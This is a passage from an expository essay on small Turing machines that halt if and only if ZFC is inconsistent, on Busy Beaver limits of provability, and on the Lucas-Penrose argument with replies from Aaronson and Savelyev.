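The smallest known number of states is thus 215. A machine of this size has 430 instructions, which take up about half a kilobyte. Its 230-state predecessor saves space by searching for a contradiction in a different theory, which is consistent if and only if ZFC is. In a post on the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) notes that this theory appears to have just one axiom schema. theHigherGeometer (2026) also reported a 192-state machine from November 2026, but it searches for a contradiction in Quine's *New Foundations*, a different set theory published in 1937, so it can't replace a ZFC machine.

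Many of the earlier machines also used a theory weaker than ZFC, without the axiom of choice or the axiom of regularity, which rules out sets that contain themselves. Ligocki and House explain why this makes no difference. The weaker theory can define the sets that are built up in stages from the empty set. When every sentence is restricted to those sets, each axiom of ZF, which is ZFC without choice, becomes a theorem of the weaker theory. A contradiction in ZF therefore translates, line by line, into a contradiction in the weaker theory. A second translation, which uses a narrower universe of sets that Gödel defined, turns a contradiction in ZFC into one in ZF. Both translations can be verified in PRA.

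If one of these machines halted, people would first suspect an error in its construction. Ligocki and House, writing when the smallest known machine had 432 states, warn that the constructions are technical and could easily contain minor bugs, and say they knew of no formal verification. For the machines with 254, 230 and 215 states, BusyBeaverWiki links to proofs that the proof checker Rocq has verified. If one of those machines halted, the result would be hard to dismiss, and one could check it separately by reading the proof of a contradiction off the machine's run.

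If the machine kept running, we would learn almost nothing. It does not prioritise promising proofs, and no computer could check even all the strings of 100 symbols. In the update above, the machine's chance of finding a contradiction that mathematicians have missed is practically zero, so its failure to halt should leave the 0.7 per cent unchanged. The fall from 7,910 states to 215 reflects better programming, so it is not evidence about ZFC either.

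If the machine ran for long enough without halting, that would prove consistency. Let BB(n) be the largest number of steps that an n-state machine can take before halting when started on a blank tape. A 215-state machine that runs for more than BB(215) steps will never halt. BusyBeaverWiki credits Oscar Cunningham with the observation that PA, with the true value of BB(215) as an extra axiom, could therefore prove Con(ZFC) by simulating the machine for that many steps.

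If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove what that value is. Aaronson points out in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* that any fixed set of axioms can settle only finitely many values of BB. ZF can prove that BB(5) is 47,176,870. The first value it cannot settle is BB(n) for some n from 6 to 215, and Aaronson has conjectured that n is at most 20, and at most 10 for PA. BB(6) already exceeds a tower of a million tens, so nobody will establish consistency by waiting for a machine to run past BB(n) steps.

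### The Lucas-Penrose argument

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorems show that human minds are more than machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. *The Unprovability of Consistency* gives a basic version. Let S be the set of mathematical sentences that I accept, including the axioms of PA. If my mind is equivalent to a Turing machine, a program can list S. I can then construct Gödel's sentence G for S, which is true but does not follow from S. But I can see that G is true, so I accept it, which means that G is in S. This is a contradiction, so my mind is not equivalent to a Turing machine.

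The weak step is "I can see that G is true". Gödel's theorem shows only that if S is consistent, then G is true. To accept G, I must therefore already accept that S is consistent and recognise S as the list of my own beliefs. The argument shows that a consistent reasoner cannot at once be a machine, know which machine it is, and be certain of its own consistency under that description. Lucas and Penrose conclude that the reasoner is not a machine, while the notes suggest instead that it does not know which machine it is, since people may not be fully aware of their own mathematical beliefs.

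Aaronson gives up the third. A reader had suggested to him that a computer might assign a theorem a probability of 99.9 per cent but could not, as people do, be certain of it without proof. Aaronson replied that mathematicians are not absolutely certain of the unproven consistency of formal systems, "any more than machines would be". He added that if the reader meant the feeling of certainty, the reader could make the same point about conscious experience with the taste of strawberries, without Gödel.

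Many mathematicians would say they are certain of Con(PA), and they may well be. This does not help Lucas, because a machine that reasons in ZFC also proves Con(PA). His argument requires certainty that all one's beliefs are consistent with one another, including opinions about the more speculative parts of set theory, and hardly anyone would claim such certainty.

The best counter-reply is that people make mistakes but also correct them. On this view, the relevant beliefs are the ones that a mathematician, or the whole community, would keep for good, and these might be consistent even if today's beliefs are not. Savelyev (2020) proves a version of Gödel's theorem for such reasoners, so making occasional errors and correcting them does not avoid incompleteness. His reasoner may assert a sentence and later retract it, and it *stably* asserts a sentence if it eventually asserts it and never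 retracts it again. If a Turing machine can generate this sequence of assertions and retractions, and everything that the reasoner stably asserts is true, then one can construct a true sentence that it never stably asserts.

This answers the objection that Gödel's theorem applies only to reasoners who never err, but it doesn't answer Aaronson. To recognise Savelyev's sentence as true, a mathematician would have to be sure that all her lasting beliefs are true, and she can't consult them in advance. She may be 99 per cent sure that they are, and should then be at least 99 per cent sure of the sentence. A machine could hold the same two beliefs, and the earlier agent that was 99 per cent sure of its own certainties held them coherently.
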